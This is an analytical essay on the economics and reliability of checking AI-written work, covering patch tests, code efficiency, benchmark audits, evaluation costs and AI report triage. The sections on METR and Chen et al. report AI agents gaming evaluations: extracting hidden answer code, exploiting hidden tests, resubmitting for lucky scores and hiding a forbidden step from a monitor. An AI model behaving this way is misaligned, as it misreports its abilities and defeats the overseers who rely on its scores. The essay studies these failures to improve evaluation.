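The adjustment is also uncertain. With only 47 human fixes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would still leave a gap of about 16 to 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

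If maintainers approve only 68% of the changes that their own projects accepted, one reviewer's verdict from reading a change is also a noisy measure of quality.

### Faults that pass unnoticed

A security patch has to stop every way of exploiting a flaw, but a test may try only one. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an August test of AI-written patches, in which two models tried to fix six recent flaws that each needed changes in several places. One flaw, in the Spring AI library, let an attacker's text reach a component that runs it as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text. This may stop the attack that 1Password had shown them, but a differently worded one might still get through. A proper fix replaces the component with a restricted version.

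1Password generated 6,480 patches and excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix. The rest turned out as follows:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed what the program does | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows had a weakness like the one in Spring AI. Some patches in the second row rejected valid input along with malicious input, which a test that runs only the attack would miss.

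Each patch cost $2 to $3 to generate and test, or about $8 to $11 per clean patch at the average success rate. These figures don't include the work of finding the clean patch among roughly four, which 1Password says is far from trivial. Even with correct guidance about the flaw, only 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% with wrong guidance.

These were hard cases, and 1Password has since acknowledged criticism that its default settings and cost limits may have held the models back. Results on other material are better. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* found that models detected and repaired about half of the problems in October 2024 and 75–80% in September 2025. Anthropic advised 1Password to check patches by running them rather than inspecting them, but to keep experts as the final reviewers. Testing the patches with more varied attacks and plenty of valid input would probably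 have caught many of the bad ones without anyone reading them.

Other faults never cause a visible failure. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026), by Tran, Lewis and colleagues at Google, examines 3.52 million code changes made at a large technology company between April 2025 and April 2026. It focuses on C++, a language programmers often choose for speed. Developers reverted AI-written changes about 0.9 times as often as human ones, so a manager who counted only reverts would have thought the AI-written code slightly better.

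The AI-written code used more resources, however. Over the year, computing time grew to 1.31 times its starting level in functions written mostly by AI and 1.25 times in those written mostly by people, a difference of about 5%. For memory, the difference was about 8%. The AI-written code had about twice as many loops and relied less on library functions that specialists have optimised. It also more often copied data that it could have moved.

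Reviewers made up for some of the AI-written code's faults before release. AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones and drew 1.92 times as many comments that the author had to resolve before merging. Size probably explains part of these differences, since the median AI-written change had 89 lines and the median human-written one had 33. Tran and colleagues didn't adjust these comparisons for size. AI-heavy functions may also do different work from other functions, which could affect how many resources they use.

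Still, this is a problem only with tests that check nothing but whether the output is right, because a company can also measure computing time and memory without reading any code. The inefficiency may also be quite easy to reduce. In a trial with 50 functions, telling the model which kinds of inefficiency to avoid cut the relevant warnings by 11%.

### How many passes are enough

Suppose a program fails in a share p of uses, and each test resembles a use picked at random. As when a reviewer samples code changes, the chance that n tests in a row find nothing wrong is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n passes, set this chance to 5%:

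(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 passes and no failures, a reviewer can be 95% confident that the program fails in less than 1% of uses. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, 300 passes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

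| Tests passed, with no failures | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. If a test takes one second, a single computer can run 30,000 in a little over eight hours. If a person needs five minutes to judge each result, judging them all takes 2,500 hours. In practice, nobody can establish a low failure rate this way without an automatic grader. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a service that handles a million requests a day, because it could still fail 100 times a day.

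The rule holds only if the tests are independent and representative of real use. The 1.4 million checks in Bun's test suite don't meet those conditions, so they don't justify the failure rate of below about 1 in 460,000 that the rule would give. Many of them cover nearly the same thing, and Bun's developers chose them because they seemed worth checking, not by sampling what users do. The agents also kept changing the code until every check passed, so the clean result isn't a fresh sample of how the program behaves. To get one, Sumner would have needed tests that the agents hadn't used.

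Even a correct bound is little evidence of security. If only one input in a billion triggers a flaw, ordinary users may never encounter it, but an attacker who knows about it will send that input every time. Since the port, Bun's developers have run its parsers, the parts that interpret files, on 100 billion machine-generated inputs and found around 15 bugs. This is a good way to look for flaws, but the number of inputs doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed.

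### Passing the test without doing the work

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often a program fails its tests. Normally, that bound is also evidence of how often the program will fail in use. It is not reliable evidence if the person or AI agent that wrote the program found a way to pass the tests without doing what they are meant to measure. Such a program could pass all 30,000 tests and still fail for one in five customers.

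In June 2026, METR (2026) reported how badly this had affected its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. During the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The result depends on how one counts these attempts:

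| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although all three are for the same model doing the same tasks. METR considers none of them robust. Even the lowest may be too high, because METR can count only the cheating it has detected, or too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly. METR adds that the wording of the instructions may affect how much a model cheats.

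A grader that looked only at behaviour would have reported the highest figure. To get the others, METR had to examine how the model reached its answers, which is a kind of reading. Such an examination may not always work. METR is somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, but says that a future model that showed much less misbehaviour might only have learned to avoid detection.

A model can also learn to pass a particular test without breaking any rules. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its evaluations. The model then misbehaved less in that evaluation but no less in automated audits it hadn't been trained for. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

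### How automated researchers were scored

One defence is to hide some tests from whoever produces the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) combined this with several other defences in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of small language models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and tried roughly 150 training methods.

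Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. On each one, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1, the method has closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on k benchmarks, which is the kth root of the shares' product. With shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4. If a method achieves nothing on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't do well by concentrating on the easy ones.

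Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They then tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on larger models, and with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours, and the selected methods beat it in nearly all the Petri tests. These results are good evidence that the methods did more than fit the known tests. But when agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

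Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues point out this bias and say they don't regard the result as a direct comparison.

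Their system also involved a lot of reading, most of which AI did. Before any training, one AI monitor read the code to check that it didn't use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the agent's written description. Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 records of the agents' work and excluded 2.4%, or about 38, for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Others had built training data to imitate the benchmark, or had hidden a forbidden step from the monitor. The benchmark scores alone wouldn't have revealed this cheating.

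The scoring can miss both cheating and lost abilities. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors recognised. The disqualification rule covers only three abilities, so a trained model could have become worse at, say, translation without anyone noticing. The rule also allows small losses, because a method fails only if the trained model's margin of error lies entirely below the original model's.

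It is also hard to know what the training changed. A model that deceives less in every available test may have become more honest, or it may have learned what such tests look like. The hidden benchmark and Petri make the second explanation less likely, but they measure the same named behaviour in artificial settings. Anthropic's experiment with ethical dilemmas shows that the difference between the two explanations can matter. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. There would be no benchmark to work towards for a failure that nobody has described yet.

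### When reading is worth its cost

The rule for choosing which code changes to read, dqL > h, applies to any piece of work: reading is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. If the work has already passed tests, d should be the chance that a defect is still there. Suppose that chance was d₀ before testing, and that the tests catch a share s of defects. After a pass, it is

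d = d₀(1 − s) / (1 − d₀s)

Suppose a company has an AI agent rewrite the program that calculates its customers' bills. The new program has a 20% chance of containing a serious fault, which would cost $400,000. The existing tests catch 90% of such faults, and the program passes them, which lowers the chance of a fault to 2.4%. Reading all the code would take an engineer 40 hours, at $100 an hour, and she would notice half of the faults that the tests miss. Reading would therefore prevent an expected loss of about $4,900 (0.0244 × 0.5 × $400,000), slightly more than the $4,000 it would cost.

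But the company could first run the old and new programs on last year's bills and compare the results. If this costs $1,000 and catches 80% of the faults that remain, it prevents an expected loss of about $7,800, so it is a better use of money than reading. If the two programs agree, the chance of a fault drops to 0.5%, and reading all the code is no longer worthwhile:

| What the company knows | Chance of a remaining fault | Expected loss that reading prevents | Worth $4,000? |
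|---|---|---|---|
| The program passed the existing tests | 2.4% | $4,900 | Just |
| It also matched the old program on last year's bills | 0.5% | $1,000 | No |
| It passed the existing tests, but the agent may have fitted the code to them | 11% | $22,000 | Yes |

The last row assumes that the agent could see the tests while it worked, so they catch only half of the faults. The program passes the same tests as in the first row, but reading it is worth more than four times as much. A new comparison on bills the agent hasn't seen might again take less work than reading the program.

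Such comparisons can't catch some faults. Replaying old bills won't show whether one customer can open another's account. The company should read the code that controls access, even if it only tests the rest, because even a small chance of such a hole can justify the effort, as with changes to a login system.

All these inputs are guesses until someone checks them. A company can estimate the share of faults its tests miss by occasionally reading a random sample of work that passed. It should also count the extra time later spent maintaining code that works but is hard to change, which was one of the maintainers' complaints in METR's study. If the engineer's reading led to revisions that saved ten hours of maintenance a year, it would save as much time as it took within four years, even if she found no faults. Reading a script that someone will run once and delete would save no maintenance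 time.

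## What it costs to build an evaluation and keep it correct

The company that rewrote its billing program already had tests and an old program to compare with the new one. Much of the work that AI agents do has neither, so someone has to build the checks first.

Building an evaluation takes the same experts who would otherwise review the work, but at an earlier stage. A reviewer can judge a finished solution, but the builder of an evaluation has to write down what separates good solutions from bad ones before seeing any, and her criteria have to cover solutions she would never have thought of. If an agent later finds an unusual but correct answer, the grader still applies the rule its author chose, while a reviewer could think it over. In return, the experts' hours no longer grow with each new piece of work.

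### Building fifty tasks

Suppose a company wants to know, whenever a new version of an AI coding agent comes out, whether to switch to it. It could give each version the same 50 tasks and have an engineer read the resulting code. At two hours per result and $100 an hour, reading costs $200 per result, or $10,000 per version. Or the company could build an evaluation that scores the results automatically. These invented figures show where the time might go:

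| Step | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write 50 tasks, each with a reference solution | 150 | $15,000 |
| Have a second engineer solve each task from its description alone, and time her | 100 | $10,000 |
| Write a grader for each task | 100 | $10,000 |
| Run some agents and read what the graders accepted and rejected | 100 | $10,000 |
| Keep the tasks and solutions away from the agents and out of training data | 50 | $5,000 |
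| Total | 500 | $50,000 |

The company needs the second engineer to solve the task because its author knows what she meant and can't easily tell whether her description is clear. If their solutions disagree, the description may be ambiguous or the reference solution may be wrong. The time the second engineer takes also gives the company an idea of how hard the task is for a person.

In the fourth step, the builders need to read both rejected solutions, to find false rejections, and accepted ones, to find false acceptances. They may be tempted to skip the accepted ones, because a pass usually doesn't make people suspicious the way a surprising failure does. They also have to look for ways to pass without doing the work, like those GPT-5.6 Sol found in METR's tests.

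### When the building cost pays off

If an evaluation costs F to build, reading one result costs r and one automated run costs v, each use saves r − v. The number of uses that pays for the evaluation is

F / (r − v)

With F at $50,000, r at $200 and v at $5, the break-even point is 50,000/195, or about 257 results. At 50 results per version, the company recovers its money while testing the sixth version. If it tested only one version, it would spend about $40,000 more than it would by reading the results.

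The formula assumes that the evaluation stays useful for long enough. Suppose a new version comes out every month, and the company spends $2,000 a month repairing tasks and updating the software they depend on. It then saves $7,750 a month, and the outcome depends on how long the evaluation lasts:

| Useful life | Results judged | Gain or loss compared with reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 150 | −$26,750 |
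| 6 months | 300 | −$3,500 |
| 12 months | 600 | +$43,000 |
| 24 months | 1,200 | +$136,000 |

At six months the company has judged more than 257 results and has still lost money, because of the upkeep.

How long an evaluation stays useful depends partly on its purpose. A test suite like Bun's remains useful even when every version passes, because it can still catch a later version that fails. An evaluation for choosing between agents loses most of its value once they all score near the top. It may also stop being useful if its answers leak or the company needs agents for different work.

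The formula also assumes that the automated grader is as accurate as the engineer. If the grader's error rate is 5 percentage points higher and each mistake costs $1,000, the company loses an average of $50 per result. This reduces the saving from $195 to $145, so it takes 345 results to recover the building cost. Published audits of well-known evaluations suggest that 5 points may be too low.

### Tests that reject good code

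SWE-bench, the source of the coding problems in METR's study of maintainers' decisions, avoids much of the work of building an evaluation by reusing issues that open-source projects have already resolved. The project's own fix is the reference solution, and its tests serve as the grader. Some of these tests fail until someone fixes the issue. Others pass both before and after the fix, to confirm that the change broke nothing else.

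SWE-bench grades fixes with tests that maintainers wrote to check their own fix, so the tests can reject other correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the unfair problems. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 of those problems became SWE-bench Verified. That took about 5,100 reviews, or about ten for each problem kept.

It wasn't enough. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose the ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems:

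- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of one particular solution. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix with a differently named function fails immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.
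- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, which is where one would expect to find unfair tests. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the full set, and that is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the problems in the set. The audit was also poorly suited to finding false acceptances, because tests that let bad fixes through would mostly be in problems o3 solved reliably. METR's maintainers rejected many fixes that passed the tests, which is some reason to think such tests exist.

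If none of the 82 problems could be solved fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Much of the remaining difference between models may therefore have come from guessing what the tests required.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them public. It later audited that one too, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes:

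1. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and how models had tried to solve it. It flagged 286 tasks.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
3. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. This route found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

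OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, since only the flagged tasks got a deep review. The engineers differed most from the agents and researcher over tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents and researcher chose it in 4.1%.

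The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of those passes. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or learned it in training.

Engineers did 1,430 reviews for this audit. At an hour per review and $100 an hour, those reviews would have cost $143,000. These rates are from my invented company, not OpenAI, and the total is nearly three times what the invented company spent building its whole evaluation. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. Experts would then do more of their work at the start and probably less in audits.

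### Keeping the answers secret

Models are trained on public code, and the solutions to SWE-bench's problems are public. To test whether models had memorised them, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official fix and 15 turns to get each model to reveal it. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and for the worst cases a further check made sure that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much.

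All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce an official fix or a problem description word for word for at least some problems. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced both, including the line numbers in the fix.

Leaks and unfair tests can hide each other. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that the setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. A model that hadn't learned this in training would fail, however well it programmed.

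OpenAI recommends protecting published tasks with passwords and marking them with canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers find the tasks and remove them from training data. Both depend on other people's cooperation. Writing new tasks and keeping them private is more reliable, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

### Wrong answers in a private mathematics test

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, has several hundred original mathematics problems, of which only twelve are public. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of them and can see the problems and solutions except for a set of 50 that Epoch holds back. So a company may have access to a private evaluation that is used to measure its own models.

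Grading is simple because a model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and a computer compares this with the reference answer. Making sure the reference answer is correct is difficult, since a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours and the hardest take days.

Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before Epoch AI accepted it. Epoch then commissioned second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, however, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right and promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

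Epoch AI released the corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The 50 hardest problems had a slightly lower error rate (38%) than the rest (43%), so the errors weren't confined to research-level questions.

A random sample would have given a fair estimate only if the second reviewers noticed the errors. If 42% of problems had errors and the second reviewers found errors in 5%, then q, the share of defects that a reader notices in the sampling formula for code changes, was only about 12%. The two reviews may have used different definitions of an error, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. A reviewer who follows a written solution can easily accept a wrong step that she would have avoided by solving the problem herself.

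Having a second mathematician solve all 350 problems from scratch would have avoided much of this, but at eight hours each and $100 an hour, it would have cost $280,000. AI has made a cheaper check possible. When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the official one, a person can recheck that problem first. This check won't find errors that the models share with the author.

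Correcting an evaluation also makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones. Someone has to rerun the older models on the corrected version to tell how much of a higher score comes from a better model and how much from a better answer key.

### A contest for questions that models got wrong

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected difficult questions for their evaluation, Humanity's Last Exam, without employing all the experts who wrote them. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed. The $500,000 in prizes comes to $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, which is cheap for graduate-level material.

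Before anyone reviewed a question for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), several leading AI models tried to answer it. Exact-answer questions advanced only if every model failed. For multiple-choice questions, one model could answer correctly, in case it was guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to get a question past the models, and about 13,000 questions passed. After reviews and revisions, 6,000 candidates remained. Scale AI says that 3,000 were in the first public release, which later shrank to 2,500.

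This filter saves reviewers from reading questions that are too easy. But a model counts as failing when its answer differs from the contributor's, so a question also gets through if the model is right and the contributor is wrong.

Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong answer key. The models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, so 190 of those get through. They rarely make the same mistake as the contributor, so nearly all of the 50 faulty questions get through too. The share with a wrong key has risen from 5% to 21%. In general, if a share w of questions have wrong keys and the models correctly answer a share a of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys after the filter is about

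w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a))

The problem gets worse as models improve. If models can answer 95% of the sound questions, just over half of the questions that get through have wrong answer keys.

In Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of the attempts got past the models. If attempts with wrong answer keys always got through, errors in 3% of all attempts would have put errors in about 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The 16% is rough because some attempts may have been new versions of the same question.

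The prizes may have made matters worse without anyone cheating. Writing a subtly mistaken question that defeats every leading model may take far less expertise than writing a sound one, and the filter accepts both. Contributors could also revise a question after seeing how the models did, and the organisers encouraged them to change details such as the number of choices if a model had reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

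The reviewers all had graduate degrees, and each question got one to three reviews in the first round. They could have caught the wrong answer keys, but the organisers didn't expect them to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Spending even one hour on each of the 13,000 questions would have taken one person more than six working years. The organisers instead put the checking off until after the release, when they offered a bounty for error reports. They also removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web.

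### How many answers were wrong

FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI agents for scientific research, audited all 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images, rather than only suspicious ones. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse's own literature-searching agent and independent experts checked the answers. They found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

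The organisers' own figures are lower. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Nature version of their paper, says that students from top American universities fully solved a sample of 200 questions. The organisers used the results to remove or revise similar questions, then repeated the audit on another 200. (The earlier preprint gives 300 for both samples.) When a student disagreed with the official answer, the question's author could reply. The organisers finally estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers. A sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

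In response to FutureHouse, the organisers also had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found disagreement on about 18%. They say the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert had been enough to count against a question. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the official answer by drawing on an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. The organisers add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

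The first point is a good reason not to treat every objection as an error. The other two are less reassuring, because the organisers had asked for unambiguous answers that experts in the field would accept. If an answer rests on an unpublished experiment, neither a reviewer nor a model can tell whether the answer key is correct, so a model's failure on that question reveals little.

Even by the organisers' estimate, a model that answered every question correctly might score only about 85%. They plan to update a separate version, HLE-Rolling, with corrections and new questions, so that researchers can switch to it when models approach the original's limit.

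Humanity's Last Exam published most of its questions, which meant models could be trained on them but also let FutureHouse check them within months. FrontierMath's problems were less likely to leak, but many of their errors remained until Epoch reviewed them itself. Builders can get some of both advantages by publishing part of an evaluation and keeping the rest private, as Humanity's Last Exam did, but the private part then needs its own independent checkers.

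### Why long tasks cost so much

METR's time horizons depend on how long skilled people take to complete each task, and METR is short of long tasks with measured human times. The cost of obtaining them rises at least in proportion to the length of the task. Suppose METR wanted 20 tasks of a given length, with three people completing each one at $100 an hour:

| Length of task | Cost of timing people on 20 tasks |
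|---|---|
| 1 hour | $6,000 |
| 8 hours | $48,000 |
| 40 hours | $240,000 |
| 160 hours | $960,000 |

These are my assumptions, not METR's prices, and the real increase is probably steeper. People are more likely to give up on a month-long task, and METR would have to pay for their unfinished attempts too. Few experts can spare a month, and someone who has done a task once can't give an independent time for it again. Someone also has to write the task.

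An organisation that can't afford many long tasks gets less certain results. If a model completes three out of five, its true success rate could plausibly be from 15% to 95%. If it completes 60 out of 100, the range is about 50% to 70%. Timing three people on each of 100 tasks that take 40 hours would cost $1.2 million at $100 an hour.

Estimating how long tasks take humans is much cheaper than measuring it. But if experts consistently underestimate how long big projects take, every time horizon based on their estimates will be too short. The shortage of long tasks matters more as models improve. When METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success, the resulting time horizon was already too long to measure reliably. Better detection of cheating wouldn't by itself let METR measure a model that honestly completed tasks of that length.

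### When each run is slow or needs a person

A program can't grade some work by checking it against an answer key. For GDPval, OpenAI's evaluation of professional work, experts in each field write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. For the second batch of First Proof, a day and a half of expert refereeing at $100 an hour would cost $1,200 per proof, about 100 times the cost of having ChatGPT 5.5 Pro write one.

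In such cases v is close to r, and an evaluation saves little on each use. If a good rubric lets the company's engineer grade a result in an hour and a half instead of two hours, v is $150 and the break-even point rises from 257 results to 1,000. The rubric may still be worth having because it makes verdicts more consistent. A model could also apply the rubric for much less, if its verdicts are accurate enough.

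Fully automatic runs can be slow too. Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, used AI agents to design database software for particular machines. Measuring one candidate under different loads took about four hours, so the search ran for weeks. At that speed, 257 runs would take 43 days on one set of machines. If the machines cost $10 an hour, v would be $40 and the break-even point would be 313 runs, so the delay may be a bigger problem than the expense.

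They propose having a language model discard weak candidates before the full measurement. They also want a shared library of formal specifications, exact statements of how a database must behave, which builders could combine instead of starting from scratch. The library is still a plan, but it could lower F for everyone who uses it.

Measuring speed also doesn't show whether the software is correct. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave an agent $50 to build a fast data store, and it produced one that sometimes lost users' changes. In another, the software ran fast, but parts of it could interfere with each other when they ran at the same time. The automatic checks missed this fault, and the researchers found it by inspecting the software themselves.

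## Using AI systems as reviewers

An evaluation is worth building when the same tasks recur. Most bug reports and papers are one of a kind, so nobody can build a test for each, and someone has to read them. AI systems can do some of this reading for a dollar or two per submission. The harm from their mistakes depends largely on what happens after they give a verdict.

### From spotting duplicates to deciding alone

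An AI system has the least authority when it only looks for duplicate reports. HackerOne has agents for this, and Lee says open-source projects especially need them, because several researchers often run AI scanners on the same code. If the system only points to an earlier report, a person can compare the two in minutes, and a false match does little damage.

Ranking submissions gives an AI system some influence over which ones people review. HackerOne's routing system sends each report to an analyst according to the skills it needs, its severity and the reporter's record. The system doesn't reject any reports, but when the backlog keeps growing, analysts may never reach the ones at the bottom. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly left newcomers' applications unread.

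An assistant can also draft the decision on a bug report. HackenProof's *AI-Powered Bug Bounty Triage* describes software that lets a model such as Claude open a report, compare it with the programme's scope, look for duplicates and draft a reply, which a person can still correct. Nitu warns in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* that a general model can summarise a report but can't reliably triage it until someone has taught it the product's architecture, its known false positives and what counts as evidence.

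The next step is to let the system close clear cases. HackerOne (2025) introduced its triage service as a combination of AI agents and human expertise, and the company has since begun to close some reports automatically. If nobody at the programme reads a closed report, only its sender can notice that it was wrongly rejected, and the sender may give up.

A system that decides alone can also make false acceptances, and no person catches them before they reach the product. The company that set out to double its output sent some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. At every level above the first, submitters can also word their work to sway the automated reviewer.

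### Why a 90% filter passes mostly bad reports

Suppose a project receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are valid, and an AI filter correctly classifies 90% of the valid reports and 90% of the invalid ones. It passes 45 valid reports and 95 invalid ones, and rejects 5 valid ones. About two-thirds of the 140 reports it passes are invalid, even though it is right 90% of the time, because the project received 19 invalid reports for every valid one.

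A filter's *precision* is the share of the reports it passes that are valid, here 45 out of 140, or 32%. Its *recall*, or coverage, is the share of all valid reports that it passes, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. This filter is very useful despite its low precision. At four hours per report, it would cut the project's review time from 4,000 hours to 560, and the time per valid finding from 80 hours to about 12.

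A filter's precision also depends on the share of reports that are valid. If half of the reports were valid, the same filter would have a precision of 90%, and its precision would fall as the share of invalid reports rose. Figures in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) imply that the share of valid reports has fallen by about a third since January 2025. If that share went from 30% to 20%, this filter's precision would drop from 79% to 69%.

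Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a system finds rare cases. If 2% of reports were critical, a system that never labeled any report critical would be 98% accurate.

### Where to set the threshold

Many filters give each report a score, and the project decides how high the score must be before a person reads the report. As with code changes, a report is worth reading when the expected loss from skipping it exceeds the cost of reading it. If missing a valid report costs L and reading a report costs h, the project should read any report whose chance of being valid is above h/L. If reading a report costs $400, that threshold is 4% when a miss would cost $10,000 and 0.4% when it would cost $100,000.

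The table compares four settings for the same 1,000 reports. The middle one is the 90% filter. The lenient one passes 98% of valid reports and 40% of invalid ones, and the strict one passes 60% and 2%. The last three columns add the cost of reading to the cost of the lost findings:

| Setting | Reports read | Valid reports lost | Total if a loss costs $1,000 | If it costs $10,000 | If it costs $100,000 |
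|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 0 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Lenient | 429 | 1 | $172,600 | $181,600 | **$271,600** |
| Middle | 140 | 5 | $61,000 | **$106,000** | $556,000 |
| Strict | 49 | 20 | **$39,600** | $219,600 | $2,019,600 |

Each setting is the cheapest for some value of L. Above about $228,000 per lost finding, the project would do best to read everything.

L is hard to estimate. If someone else reports the same flaw next week, the project loses only a little time, but an attacker may find it first. L also varies within a project, so a single threshold is probably wrong. A project could be more lenient with reports about its login system than with reports about its charts. Basing the threshold on the severity that reporters claim would work less well, since they tend to exaggerate.

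### What the bounty platforms publish

HackenProof advertises figures for the volume and speed of its triage, such as more than 85,000 validated reports and a first validation within two hours, but no error rate. HackerOne's *Hai Triage* puts the invalid share of submissions at 60–80% and promises to filter out duplicates, spam and reports that need no action. Lee adds that some jobs that used to take nine manual steps now take one, but he doesn't say how often the agents are wrong. Customers can't work out from either company's figures how many valid reports the system has closed.

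The software company Elastic has published much more about a triage system it built for its own bounty. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* says that the programme received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, and that a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical one. The new system costs about $2 per report:

1. HackerOne's AI screens the report first. Elastic's system sees only those that it sends on.
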